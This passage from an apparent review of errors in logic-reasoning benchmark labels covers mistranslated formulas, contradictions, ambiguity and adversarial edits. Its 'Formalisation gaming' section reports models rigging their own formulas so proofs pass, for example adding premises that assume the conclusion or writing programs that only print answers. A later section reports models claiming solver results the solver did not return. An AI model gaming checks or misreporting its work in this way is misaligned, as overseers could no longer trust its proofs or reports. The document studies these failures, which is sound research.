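That is a minimum, because some stories contain several errors. The formulas for one story about a school club misspell "Student" as "Studen" and the name "bonnie" as "bonne", and omit part of a condition. The 32% given earlier for FOLIO also counts entries rather than sentences, since it represents the 88 entries with the wrong meaning. Each MALLS entry is one sentence, so its 42% is a rate per sentence. That figure comes from only 100 entries, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points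 either way.

A solver's label applies to a whole problem, meaning a story with one conclusion. Each problem uses only two entries, so 117 wrong entries must affect at least 59 of the 202 problems, or 29%. The real figure is probably much higher, since several conclusions usually share a story.

Only conclusions have labels, so the 8.4% refers to the 202 conclusions, not all 275 entries. Canoğlu and Qara describe a FOLIO label that they believe is wrong. The premises imply that Subway does not get many negative reviews, and one premise is that some restaurants without take-out do. The conclusion is that Subway has no take-out, and it is labeled False. That label would follow if *all* restaurants without take-out got many negative reviews, but since the premise says only "some", the answer is Unknown.

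When the auditors ran the solver Z3 on FOLIO's original formulas, its verdict differed from FOLIO's label 18% of the time. They attribute most of these disagreements to faulty formulas, and a few to background knowledge the text doesn't state. If the 18% also refers to the 202 conclusions, there were about 36 disagreements, and at most 17 of them can involve a wrong label. In the other 19 or more, the label was right and the solver's verdict was wrong, so replacing the human labels with the solver's would have introduced at least as many errors as it removed.

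The comparison also missed at least 23 problems with faulty formulas. At least 59 problems had a faulty formula, but only about 36 showed a disagreement. The missed errors either didn't change the verdict or changed it to match a wrong label.

The auditors then tested three models on translating sentences into formulas. They gave each model a sentence and a list of predicates, and counted its formula as correct if Z3 found it equivalent to the reference formula.

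| Model | FOLIO, original → corrected | MALLS, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% → 74.2% | 66.0% → 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% → 58.5% | 52.1% → 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% → 61.5% | 49.0% → 68.0% |

The reviewers had also revised the lists of predicates, so part of the gain may come from clearer vocabulary. The scores measure translation, so they don't show how much the corrections would change a model's score on FOLIO's questions. But they do show that bad references can hide differences between models. Gemma led Qwen3 by about 3 points on the original FOLIO formulas and by about 16 on the corrected ones.

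### Labels that rest on a contradiction

A mistranslation can also make the premises contradict each other, and a prover can prove anything from contradictory premises. Canoğlu and Qara measured how often this happened in their system. The system prompts a language model for an answer and a proof in small steps, and a prover checks a formal version of each step. If the model answers "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the query from the translated premises and the steps that passed, and if that fails, it tries to prove the query's negation. The system adopts whichever one the prover proves.

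Across five models and four datasets, this changed 378 answers, 326 of them to the right label and 52 to a wrong one. In 41 of the 52, the formulas were contradictory. The system tries the query before its negation, so it changed all 41 answers to True. Another 28 answers became True because of contradictory formulas, and these happened to be right. When the formulas were consistent, about 96% of the changes were right.

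In 56 of these 69 cases, the translated premises contradicted each other before the system added any proof steps. All 56 came from ProverQA. A language model wrote ProverQA's text, but the translation step is the same as for human-written text. In 17 of the 56, the translator had treated an exclusive "either … or" as inclusive.

One problem includes the premise that everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults" can express themselves. Another premise is that Michelle cannot express herself, and the rest imply that she thinks outside the box. If "or" is inclusive, thinking outside the box is enough to make her able to express herself, which contradicts the second premise. In ProverQA, "or" is meant to be exclusive here, so the rule doesn't apply to someone who does both. Michelle must then also bring joy to adults, and the premises are consistent. They imply that she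 is not creative, but the prover had "proved" that she is.

The inclusive reading caused trouble because it made the rule stronger. The phrase is the rule's condition, and "A or B or both" is a weaker condition than "A or B but not both", so it is easier to meet and the rule applies in more cases.

The system could refuse to change an answer when the formulas are contradictory. On ProverQA, this would raise the share of changes that are right from 78% to 96%, but it would lower overall accuracy by 1.5 points, because 27 of the answers that were right by luck would go back to "uncertain". Keeping those answers might make sense for a system that must answer every question, but someone who certifies labels should reject them, because a proof from contradictory formulas has no connection to the right answer.

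Sometimes the contradiction is in the original text. Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems, from two stories, whose premises conflict. In one story, James works in the lab, but a later premise contradicts this, so a faithful translation is contradictory too. A consistency check can't show whether the translation or the original problem is at fault, but contradictory premises can't support a label in either case.

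### Formalisation gaming

If a language model writes both the formulas and the proof, it can make a hard proof easy by changing the formulas. Kim and colleagues call this formalisation gaming, which they define as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof a faithful translation would not. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 by having them write formulas and proofs in Lean for 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of multi-step reasoning questions.

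The models translated the text into Lean and wrote the proof in one pass. In the baseline condition, they chose the answer themselves. In the directed condition, the researchers told them to prove that the conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false. The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of the outputs.

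Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When the models gave a definite answer in the baseline condition, they were right 94% to 98% of the time. When told to prove a particular answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases, even with the hint.

The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the translations behind 124 wrong answers, and it rated 95 of them faithful. A valid proof from a faithful translation cannot give a wrong answer, so in those 95 cases either the recorded label was wrong, the text was contradictory or ambiguous, the model's answer didn't match its own proof, or the judge missed an error. The hint seems to have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 wrong answers in the nudged condition came from translations rated unfaithful, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions.

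In a two-stage version, each model first translated the problem into formulas, then received them back with instructions to prove the conclusion without changing the formulas. The two models failed in different ways.

GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 of about 900 runs. Kim and colleagues examined 105 of these additions:

- 59 simply assumed the conclusion.
- 17 stated common knowledge that was missing from the text.
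- 13 had no basis in the text or in common knowledge.
- 12 made the premises contradictory.
- Four were of other kinds, including two that the judge considered faithful.

GPT-5 mostly did this after earlier proof attempts had failed. A program can detect it by comparing the formulas before and after the proof stage.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formulas at the second stage, and its errors were in the original translation. One FOLIO premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. Proving the conclusion from the premise requires a rule connecting the place with the event. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise with the same formula as the conclusion, even though it had noted in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. The answer, True, matched the label, and the judge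 didn't flag the substitution.

A dataset builder might keep requesting new translations until the solver's verdict matches the human label. This removes some bad translations, but it keeps any that reach the right label by assuming it.

In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme version of this. They asked models to turn scheduling problems and logic grids into programs that compute the answer. In some cases, DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem in its reasoning and wrote a program that just prints the solution. Editing such a program makes no sense because it contains no constraints.

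More often in their study, the model misstated a constraint, such as by entering a start time as an end time. They hand-checked 80 examples with semantic errors from GPT-5 and Qwen3, and most were of this kind. The solver finds a plan for the wrong constraints and reports no error, so the model gets no signal to revise.

### When the translator corrects the text

A translator may also correct a false statement that it was supposed to translate as written, producing a true formula. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction.

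*LeanSide* (2026) checks students' mathematical proofs by having a model translate the steps into Lean. If Lean rejects a translation, the model tries again. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%), but for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). A common cause was a student mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, that made the formula invalid in Lean. The model corrected the mistake to get the formula accepted, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

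A translator could also undo an adversarial edit, because these edits often make a text less plausible. Suppose an attacker changes "All pilots are brave" to "No pilots are brave," but the translator produces the formula for the original sentence. The solver then returns the old label, and a model that read the new sentence correctly counts as fooled. LAVA avoids translating the edited sentence by editing the formula and the text together, but it still relies on the translation of the original problem.

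### Checking a translation

Checking that the premises are consistent takes one solver call and would have prevented all 41 wrong labels that came from contradictory formulas. But none of the nine faulty translations in the table about pilots is contradictory, so all nine would pass.

Another test is to try to prove both the answer and its negation. If both attempts use the same formulas, they can both succeed only if the premises are contradictory, so this test catches the same errors as a consistency check. Canoğlu and Qara use it in a simpler system that translates the whole problem at once. The system answers True or False only if exactly one side has a proof, and "uncertain" otherwise. For a test set, it would be better to discard the problem when both sides have a proof, because "uncertain" is then no more justified than True.

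The test can reveal more if the model translates the problem separately for each attempt, as in Kim and colleagues' directed and nudged conditions. If both proofs succeed, either the premises are contradictory or at least one translation is wrong. This happened on 7 to 11 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and condition. After the researchers excluded the eight problems they attributed to the dataset, at most four remained. The test can't detect a mistranslation that the model makes both times.

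Using two different translators should catch more translation errors than using one. *HyperLogic* (2026) does this for a set of difficult Chinese logic problems. Undergraduates wrote short problems, and language models rewrote them to make them harder. Two AI agents from different companies, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then translated each finished problem separately, and solvers computed the answers. A human expert reviewed the translations with help from another agent.

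| What the expert found | Answers agreed | Answers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Both translations correct | 58.7% | 9.5% (same answer in different notation) |
| One translation needed correction | – | 81.1% |
| Both translations needed correction | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| Ambiguous text | 14.3% | 4.2% |

When the two agents disagreed, one of them had usually made a mistake. But both translations also needed correction in more than a quarter of the cases where the agents agreed, so agreement was much weaker evidence that the translations were correct.

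Independent mistakes would rarely produce this. If each agent independently got 20% of the answers wrong, and two wrong answers matched half the time, only about 3% of the matching answers would be wrong. The 27% isn't directly comparable, because some of the faulty translations may still have given the right answer. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the agents often misread the same sentence in the same way. Both agents learned from a lot of similar text and read the same wording, so a phrase that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

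*HyperLogic* also looks for missing and invented rules by generating concrete situations. To find a missing rule, a program produces a situation that the formulas allow, and a checker looks for a sentence in the text that forbids it. If the translation omits "Ann is a pilot", it allows a situation where Ann is not a pilot, which the text rules out. To find an invented rule, the program removes one formula and checks what becomes possible. If the translation includes "Ben is a pilot", removing it allows a situation where Ben is not a pilot. The text permits that situation, so the formula was unjustified.

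This is easier than judging whether a formula is right in the abstract, and it can catch errors that both translators made. The result still depends on how the checker reads the text. A checker who reads "either … or" as inclusive will accept a situation where both halves are true.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses a round trip that starts from the text. A model translates the text into formulas, the formulas back into text, and that text into formulas again. A solver then tests whether the two sets of formulas are equivalent. Like round trips that start from a formula, this catches random slips but not a misreading that the model repeats.

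Checking every formula by hand is slow, so *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* first has a model classify each one as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and propose a correction where it detects a problem. Human reviewers then check the uncertain formulas first, the ones classified as incorrect next, and the approved ones last.

With Gemma 4 as the judge, people would have to review about 20% of FOLIO's entries and about 5% of MALLS's to get 90% of each dataset's formulas correct. If they reviewed the original datasets in random order, they would have to review 76% of each. These figures come from a simulation in which the reviewer never makes a mistake, and much of the reduction in reviewing comes from accepting the model's own corrections. The 10% of formulas that would still be wrong are far too many for certifying labels.

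Gemma approved about half of the formulas in each dataset, and more than 97% of those were correct. In the few wrong ones, Gemma accepted the original translator's mistake, and reviewers check approved formulas last, if at all. Anyone building a test set from these datasets should therefore also check a random sample of the approved formulas.

Reviewers can share a misreading too, especially if they see the formula before thinking about the sentence. They could instead answer a few questions from the text alone, and a solver could compare their answers with the formulas. For the problem about pilots, asking about both Ann and Ben would expose all nine errors, compared with six if the questions were only about Ann.

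## Unstated knowledge, ambiguity and noise

Even a careful translator sometimes cannot give the solver one correct problem, because the text does not fully specify it. The writer may not have said how to treat missing facts, may have relied on common knowledge, or may have used an ambiguous sentence. The text may also have lost a line or picked up errors after it was written. The solver's label then depends on how someone chose to interpret the text before running the solver.

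### False or unknown?

LAVA's attack on the problem about Dave left ten premises, and the query became "Dave is big". Only one premise, "Fiona is blue", is a fact. The recorded label is False because RuleTaker follows the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption the label is Unknown, since all ten premises hold in two very different situations:

- Fiona is blue, and nobody has any other attribute.
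- Everybody has every attribute, so Dave is big.

If a problem contains no negation, all its statements are true when everybody has every attribute. The open-world label of "Dave is big" in such a problem can therefore never be False, and deleting premises can only change it from True to Unknown.

The model that Gaskell and colleagues attacked answered True, which is wrong under both conventions, so this attack succeeds. A model that answered Unknown would be wrong only under RuleTaker's convention. To a reader told only to judge what follows from the text, Unknown seems the better answer, because nothing in the text indicates that it is complete.

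People don't reliably reason this way. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) describes a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. Students read that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and then learned that she has one. Almost all (96%) concluded that she will study late. Another group also read "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library", and most of that group did not draw the conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding a premise cannot invalidate a conclusion. When students with this extra rule learned instead that she has no essay to write, 63% concluded that she will not study late, according to *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023). That follows only if she never studies late without an essay to write, which the text doesn't state.

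The obvious remedy is to state the convention in the prompt. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, tested how well this works. In one of their scenarios, a record shows that a service passed its unit tests, and a rule allows deployment if the service passed its tests and has approval. The record doesn't mention approval. Each of the 320 scenarios appears with three different instructions about missing facts:

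- Treat them as unknown.
- Treat them as false.
- Treat them as false only for a listed set of predicates.

In 192 scenarios, the right answer depends on the instruction. The table shows how often each model got all three versions of such a scenario right. The last column covers the cases where the list includes the query's predicate, so the right answer is False.

| Model | All questions | All three versions right | Predicate on the list |
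|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

A program that ignored the instruction on how to treat missing facts and always treated them as unknown would score 70% overall, so Llama 4 Scout's 71.2% is no evidence that it followed the instruction. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests the instructions were clear. The other models often answered "unknown" when the prompt told them to treat the missing fact as false.

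Stating the convention makes the label fair, but the test then partly measures instruction following, since a model that applies another convention will fail even if its logic is sound. Results are also hard to compare across conventions. For example, *FaiRR* (2022) trained a reasoning model on open-world data and left PRover out of its comparison because PRover had been trained on closed-world labels.

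### When two words mean the same

Suppose a problem contains only "Mark is intelligent" and "If Mark is smart then John is tall". Most readers would conclude that John is tall, but a solver that receives "intelligent" and "smart" as unrelated symbols cannot derive this.

This matters for the synonym attacks on RuleTaker. After a solver recomputed the labels, success rates fell from 81% to 22% for HotFlip and from 84% to 10% for TextFooler. These lower figures assume that no synonym means the same as the original word. If every synonym did, the old labels and the higher figures would be correct.

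Let s be the share of relabelled problems in which the new words really are interchangeable with the old ones. If the model's errors are spread evenly over the relabelled problems, the true success rates are about

HotFlip: 22% + 59% × s
TextFooler: 10% + 74% × s

LAVA doesn't use synonyms, so its 28.6% doesn't change with s. HotFlip overtakes it once s exceeds about 12%, and TextFooler overtakes it at about 25%. The finding that LAVA beats both attacks therefore depends on treating nearly all synonyms as unrelated words.

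That treatment is defensible for models trained on RuleTaker. The dataset's attributes include both "nice" and "kind", and a problem may state that Erin is nice while the label of "Erin is kind" is False. A model trained on thousands of such problems has learned to treat similar words as separate attributes. The same labels would be an unfair test of a general-purpose model, which has learned the opposite from ordinary English.

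Someone could add the missing knowledge as an axiom, "Intelligent people are smart". The solver then derives that John is tall, but only because the person who wrote the axiom had already decided that the words match. Looking the words up in a thesaurus can't replace that judgment. In British English "smart" can also mean well dressed, so a thesaurus may list both "intelligent" and "elegant" under it. If a program turns both entries into two-way axioms, the solver will derive that all elegant people are intelligent, because logical equivalence is transitive even though similarity of meaning is not.

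### Knowledge that the text leaves out

Unstated facts about the world cause the same problem. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from a children's reading exercise. The text describes the arctic fox turning white in winter, and the query is that it does so because white absorbs sunlight and is warmer. A solver returns "unknown", but a person who knows that white surfaces reflect light will reject the explanation.

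The ARGOS system has a language model propose missing facts until the solver reaches an answer. The same model scores each proposal from 0 to 1 for how much it sounds like common sense and how relevant it is, and ARGOS adds the proposal if both scores exceed 0.3. If the language model's own answers agree strongly enough, ARGOS uses those instead. This is a weak way to certify labels because the proof rests on statements that a language model rated as plausible, though it may be a sensible way to answer questions.

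The method also assumes that the answer doesn't depend on which facts are added. This holds if all common sense is consistent with itself and with the text. If one set of facts proved the query and another disproved it, the two sets together would contradict the text, so they could not both be common sense.

A later paper by some of the same researchers gives up this assumption. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, ask whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention gifts. Two people can reason without error and still disagree, because they hold different beliefs about parties. The paper therefore defines the truth of a query c, given premises S, by the share of people whose beliefs would lead them to it:

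AP(S, c) = E_R[ 1(S ∧ L(R) ⊢ c) ]

Here R is a randomly chosen person, L(R) is everything that person believes, and the bracket is 1 if those beliefs and the premises together prove c. The query counts as true if more people would conclude that it is true than that it is false. In practice, a language model generates the sets of beliefs, a solver works out what follows from each, and the majority result is taken as the answer.

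Such a label is an estimate of majority opinion. If opinion divides 51 to 49, a model that reasons like the 49 percent will be marked wrong. An attacker would also need a new estimate after each edit, since an edit can change which beliefs are relevant.

### What lawyers read into a contract

Contracts show how much unstated knowledge ordinary reading involves. The labels in ContractNLI, a dataset of real non-disclosure agreements, record whether a clause supports a statement on a normal legal reading. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled a sample by the stricter standard of logical entailment.

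This changed 109 labels, including 71 from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. The paper gives the sample size as 400, but its label totals add up to 500, so the share that changed is either 27% or 22%. For example, one clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". It is no longer labelled as entailing that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose.

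Other decisions are harder to defend. One clause covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The strict label for "Confidential Information may include verbally conveyed information" is neutral, because treating speech as a form of disclosure is considered an extra assumption. But anyone who knows what "disclose" means knows that people can disclose things by speaking. The annotators had to separate the meaning of a word from knowledge about the world, and they didn't always do this consistently. Two of them agreed on 81% of labels. A logician settled the disagreements, most of which were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

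Wang and colleagues then compared how five language models performed when they judged the examples directly and when they translated the text into formulas for the solver Z3. The table shows the two most common mistakes as a percentage of all examples.

| Model | Neutral judged as entailment: model / solver | Entailment judged as neutral: model / solver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% / 3.9% | 2.5% / 5.4% |
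| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% / 1.1% | 9.8% / 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% / 8.2% | 6.5% / 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% / 12.6% | 1.3% / 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% / 11.3% | 4.2% / 27.3% |

With every model, the solver was much more conservative than the model judging directly. When a translation lacked a connecting assumption, the solver returned neutral, whereas a model judging directly tended to supply the assumption. The solver's remaining false entailments must come from the translations. One possible cause is that the translation prompt required models to write out assumptions from the legal context, while the guidelines barred annotators from assuming any legal knowledge.

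In another condition, the models were supposed to run the solver on their formulas and report its answer. They sometimes reported an entailment or contradiction when the solver, run on the same formulas, returned neutral. This happened in 15% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for Qwen2.5-72B, so a label is solver-verified only if someone other than the model runs the solver.

Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of axioms that would change a neutral label. A lawyer can then accept or reject those axioms, so nobody has to try to list all relevant legal knowledge in advance. The same idea would suit adversarial examples. The record for the problem about Mark could read "Unknown, or True if intelligent people are smart", which would give a reviewer one specific question to answer. Reviewing still takes time, and reviewers will disagree on some of the questions, like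 the one about verbal disclosure.

### Sentences with more than one reading

In each row below, a competent reader could choose either reading. The labels follow the open-world assumption.

| Premises | Query | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann either sings or dances. Ann sings. | Ann dances | At least one is true: Unknown | Exactly one is true: False |
| If Anne likes John and someone is happy then they like Beth. Anne likes John. Bob is happy. | Bob likes Beth | "They" means the happy person: True | "They" means Anne: Unknown |
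| Birds fly. Pip is a bird. | Pip flies | All birds fly: True | Birds typically fly: Unknown |
| Tall people are nice. John is 180 cm tall. | John is nice | 180 cm is tall: True | 180 cm is not tall: Unknown |

Edits can create or remove such disputes. If an attacker deletes "Ann sings", the label of "Ann dances" is Unknown on both readings. If the attacker adds "Anne is happy" to the problem about Beth, then "Anne likes Beth" is True whether "they" means the happy person, Anne, or both. As with mistranslations, checking the original problem doesn't show which edits will make a label depend on an ambiguity.

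*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives the example of "positive", which people use both for numbers above zero and for numbers that are not negative. The number 1 is positive under both readings, but if an attacker changes the 1 to 0, the label depends on the reading.

"Birds fly" is a generic, a generalization that allows exceptions. If the attacker adds that Pip is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, a reader will conclude that Pip doesn't fly. But if the formula for "Birds fly" covers *all* birds, the premises now contradict each other. RuleTaker's "Tall people are nice" has the same grammatical form, and its formula also allows no exceptions.

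Negation as failure can express the weaker reading:

flies(X) ← bird(X), not abnormal(X)
abnormal(X) ← penguin(X)

The solver then concludes that Pip flies until someone adds that he is a penguin. But the author has to list the exceptions, and if the list leaves out ostriches, the solver will conclude that an ostrich flies.

"Tall" has no sharp boundary, so a solver can certify an absurd conclusion about who is tall. The premises "Anyone who is 200 cm tall is tall" and "Anyone one millimetre shorter than a tall person is tall" each sound acceptable. Applying the second 500 times proves that somebody 150 cm tall is tall, and every step passes a proof checker. A fixed threshold prevents this, but a threshold of 180 cm makes a person of 179.9 cm "not tall". Few readers would insist on that label, so an attacker should avoid heights near the threshold.

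Another remedy for ambiguity is to record every plausible reading with its own label. Ten sentences with two readings each already give 1,024 versions, but a solver can often handle that many short problems. If the labels all agree, the ambiguity doesn't matter. If they differ, the researchers can discard the problem or accept several answers. Discarding can remove many problems from datasets like FOLIO, where nearly a fifth of entries are ambiguous. Accepting several answers makes the test easier. If both True and Unknown count as correct, a model that guesses at random among three labels passes two-thirds of the time.

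Annotators can also miss that a sentence has more than one reading. The two reviewers in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* disagreed about whether a text was ambiguous in 10% of FOLIO entries and 13% of MALLS entries. They also found 18 ambiguous sentences among 213 textbook exercises whose formulas instructors had validated. Leaving out ambiguous texts raised the translation score of Gemma 4 31B from 74% to 83% on the corrected FOLIO and from 86% to 94% on the corrected MALLS. Ambiguous sentences may be harder to translate, which would explain some of that gain, but the scoring probably also rejected some formulas because they followed a different defensible reading.

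### How far people disagree

People often disagree about entailment between everyday sentences. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five annotators label 225 pairs of sentences from SNLI, the dataset of image captions. All five agreed on 105 pairs and four agreed on another 68, but they were more divided on the other 52. Many were confident even when they disagreed, since their average confidence on a six-point scale was 5.4 when all five agreed and still 4.7 when they split three to two.

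The same annotators still disagreed when they had more information. They agreed unanimously on 92 items when they saw the photograph instead of the caption. Disagreement fell for some items, rose for others and didn't change reliably on average.

In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) analysed 3,113 premise-hypothesis pairs with 100 labels each. In one pair, the premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis is that some of these offices are very unhelpful. Of the 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Any single label for this pair would contradict the judgment of at least 51 annotators.

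Choi also found that logical words such as "not", "every" and "most" account for only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. Restricting the vocabulary so that logical words have fixed meanings would prevent the problem with "either … or", but it would probably leave most disagreements about everyday sentences unresolved.

A stricter restriction is to replace ordinary nouns and adjectives with invented ones, as *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* does. This keeps background knowledge and synonyms from affecting how a rule is interpreted, but the test no longer measures how a model reasons about ordinary language.

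These samples overstate how often people disagree in general. Choi's pairs come from a collection built from items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, and Riedler and colleagues used only pairs originally labeled neutral. Annotators of everyday sentences also don't usually apply a strict logical standard. But even the annotators of the contracts, who had to apply one, disagreed on about a fifth of them.

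In a case study of entailment labels, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that disagreement came largely from stable tendencies, with certain pairs of annotators consistently agreeing or diverging. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) likewise argues that divergent labels often reflect several plausible interpretations. A larger panel would average out random disagreement, but when disagreement is systematic, the majority vote depends on who is on the panel.

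### Typos and lost lines

Readers can usually work out the intended problem despite typos. A reader of "Mark is samrt" knows that the writer meant "smart", so the original label is still correct and there is no need to rerun the solver. Rerunning it on a literal translation could produce a wrong label, because "samrt" would become a new symbol unrelated to "smart".

Models often make such repairs themselves. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that with one type of noise, a Qwen3 model first wrote out a clean version of the problem in 67% of its responses, though not always an accurate one. But recoverable errors still lower accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) either replaced one character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters in 10% of the words in four sets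 of reasoning questions.

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Fillers such as "um" hardly affected accuracy, so added length wasn't the main problem. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to the way models split text into chunks, since a misspelled word breaks into unusual ones. Neither spell-checking nor asking the model to repair the text reliably restored accuracy.

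The effect of typos depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that 10% noise barely changed Qwen models' accuracy on entailment questions. At 70% noise, their accuracy on multi-step arithmetic fell from about 40% to about 27%. Logic problems with long proofs may behave more like the arithmetic, so a study of attacks that combine typos with logical edits should report the effect of each separately.

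Some typos do change the problem. The letters i and o are next to each other on the keyboard, so one slip can turn "Tim is tall" into "Tom is tall". If both men appear in the problem, no reader can detect the error. The same is true of digits. Zhu and colleagues found that numbers contributed most to failures on the arithmetic set GSM8K. If a typo turns a 5 into a 6, the recorded answer no longer fits the text, and a model that calculates correctly is marked wrong.

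A solver also cannot recover a missing line. It can still compute LAVA's labels, because they describe the text that remains after a deletion. But if the text is a damaged copy of a real record, the reader wants to know what the full record implied, and no solver can work that out from the remaining lines.

### Text that contradicts itself

Contradictory statements cause a different problem, because different rules for labelling them give conflicting answers. In ordinary logic, contradictory premises entail both the query and its negation. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* labels such problems "Indeterminate". Bao and colleagues label every query "False", so a query and its negation get the same label. A model that always declined to draw a conclusion from contradictory premises could score 100% under the "Indeterminate" rule and 0% under the "False" rule, or the reverse, depending only on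 which of the two words it answered with.

In one problem from *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, five rules lead from X₀ to X₅, and the premises state that X₀ is true and X₂ is false. The query is X₅. All seven instruction-tuned models scored between 0% and 0.3% on such problems, usually answering True, while the nine models trained to reason at length scored between 8% and 73%. But the prompt contains no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. Ordinary logic permits the answer True, and a reader who trusts the five rules more than the premise about X₂ would give it too. The low scores may therefore reflect a different policy for handling conflicting premises as well as a failure to notice the conflict.

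GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 56% of Bao and colleagues' contradictory queries. In a typical failure, it pointed out the contradiction and then drew the conclusion anyway. It had clearly detected the problem, so the question is what it should have done next.

Giving models an explicit option to report a contradiction removes this doubt. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory descriptions of where places lie relative to each other, and asked them either to infer a relation or to point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o reported the inconsistency in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. Because the prompt offered this option, GPT-4o's low score is much better evidence that it misses contradictions than a low score without the option would be.

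A single "unknown" label isn't enough for this purpose because it could mean that the premises leave the query open, that the text has readings with different answers, that the premises conflict, or that the model couldn't work out the answer. Separate labels for the first three would show which of these a model detected. However, the prompt would have to explain the labels, and models may still misuse them, as gpt-oss-120b did when it labeled questions as open that the premises settled. A test that rewards abstention therefore needs many problems with definite answers.

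### Logics that tolerate contradiction

Paraconsistent logics stop a contradiction from proving everything. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use one that records separately whether there is evidence for and against a statement. If a text states both that Mark is smart and that he isn't, "Mark is smart" has evidence on both sides. "Sarah is a bald eagle" has none, so the conflict about Mark doesn't affect it. Allen and colleagues also recommend this kind of logic for vague predicates, since it doesn't force every statement to be true or false.

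In their system, a language model supplies the evidence. When asked about the claim that America was discovered in 1492, the model could neither verify nor refute it, because the answer depends on whose discovery counts. The rules of the logic remain sound whatever the model answers, but the conclusions are only as reliable as those answers. For adversarial examples, it would be safer to take the evidence from the text alone.

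The main drawback of these logics is that they also give up some ordinary inferences. In ordinary logic, "Ann sings or dances" and "Ann does not sing" together imply that Ann dances. In Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, on which this line of work builds, "Ann sings" could be both true and false. Both premises would then hold even if Ann didn't dance, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A model that answered True would be marked wrong, even though the problem contains no contradiction.

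Researchers could avoid this by using ordinary logic when the premises are consistent and the tolerant logic only when they conflict. But an attacker could then change the label of "Ann dances" from True to Unknown by adding "Mark is smart" and "Mark is not smart" to the problem, although neither sentence is related to Ann.
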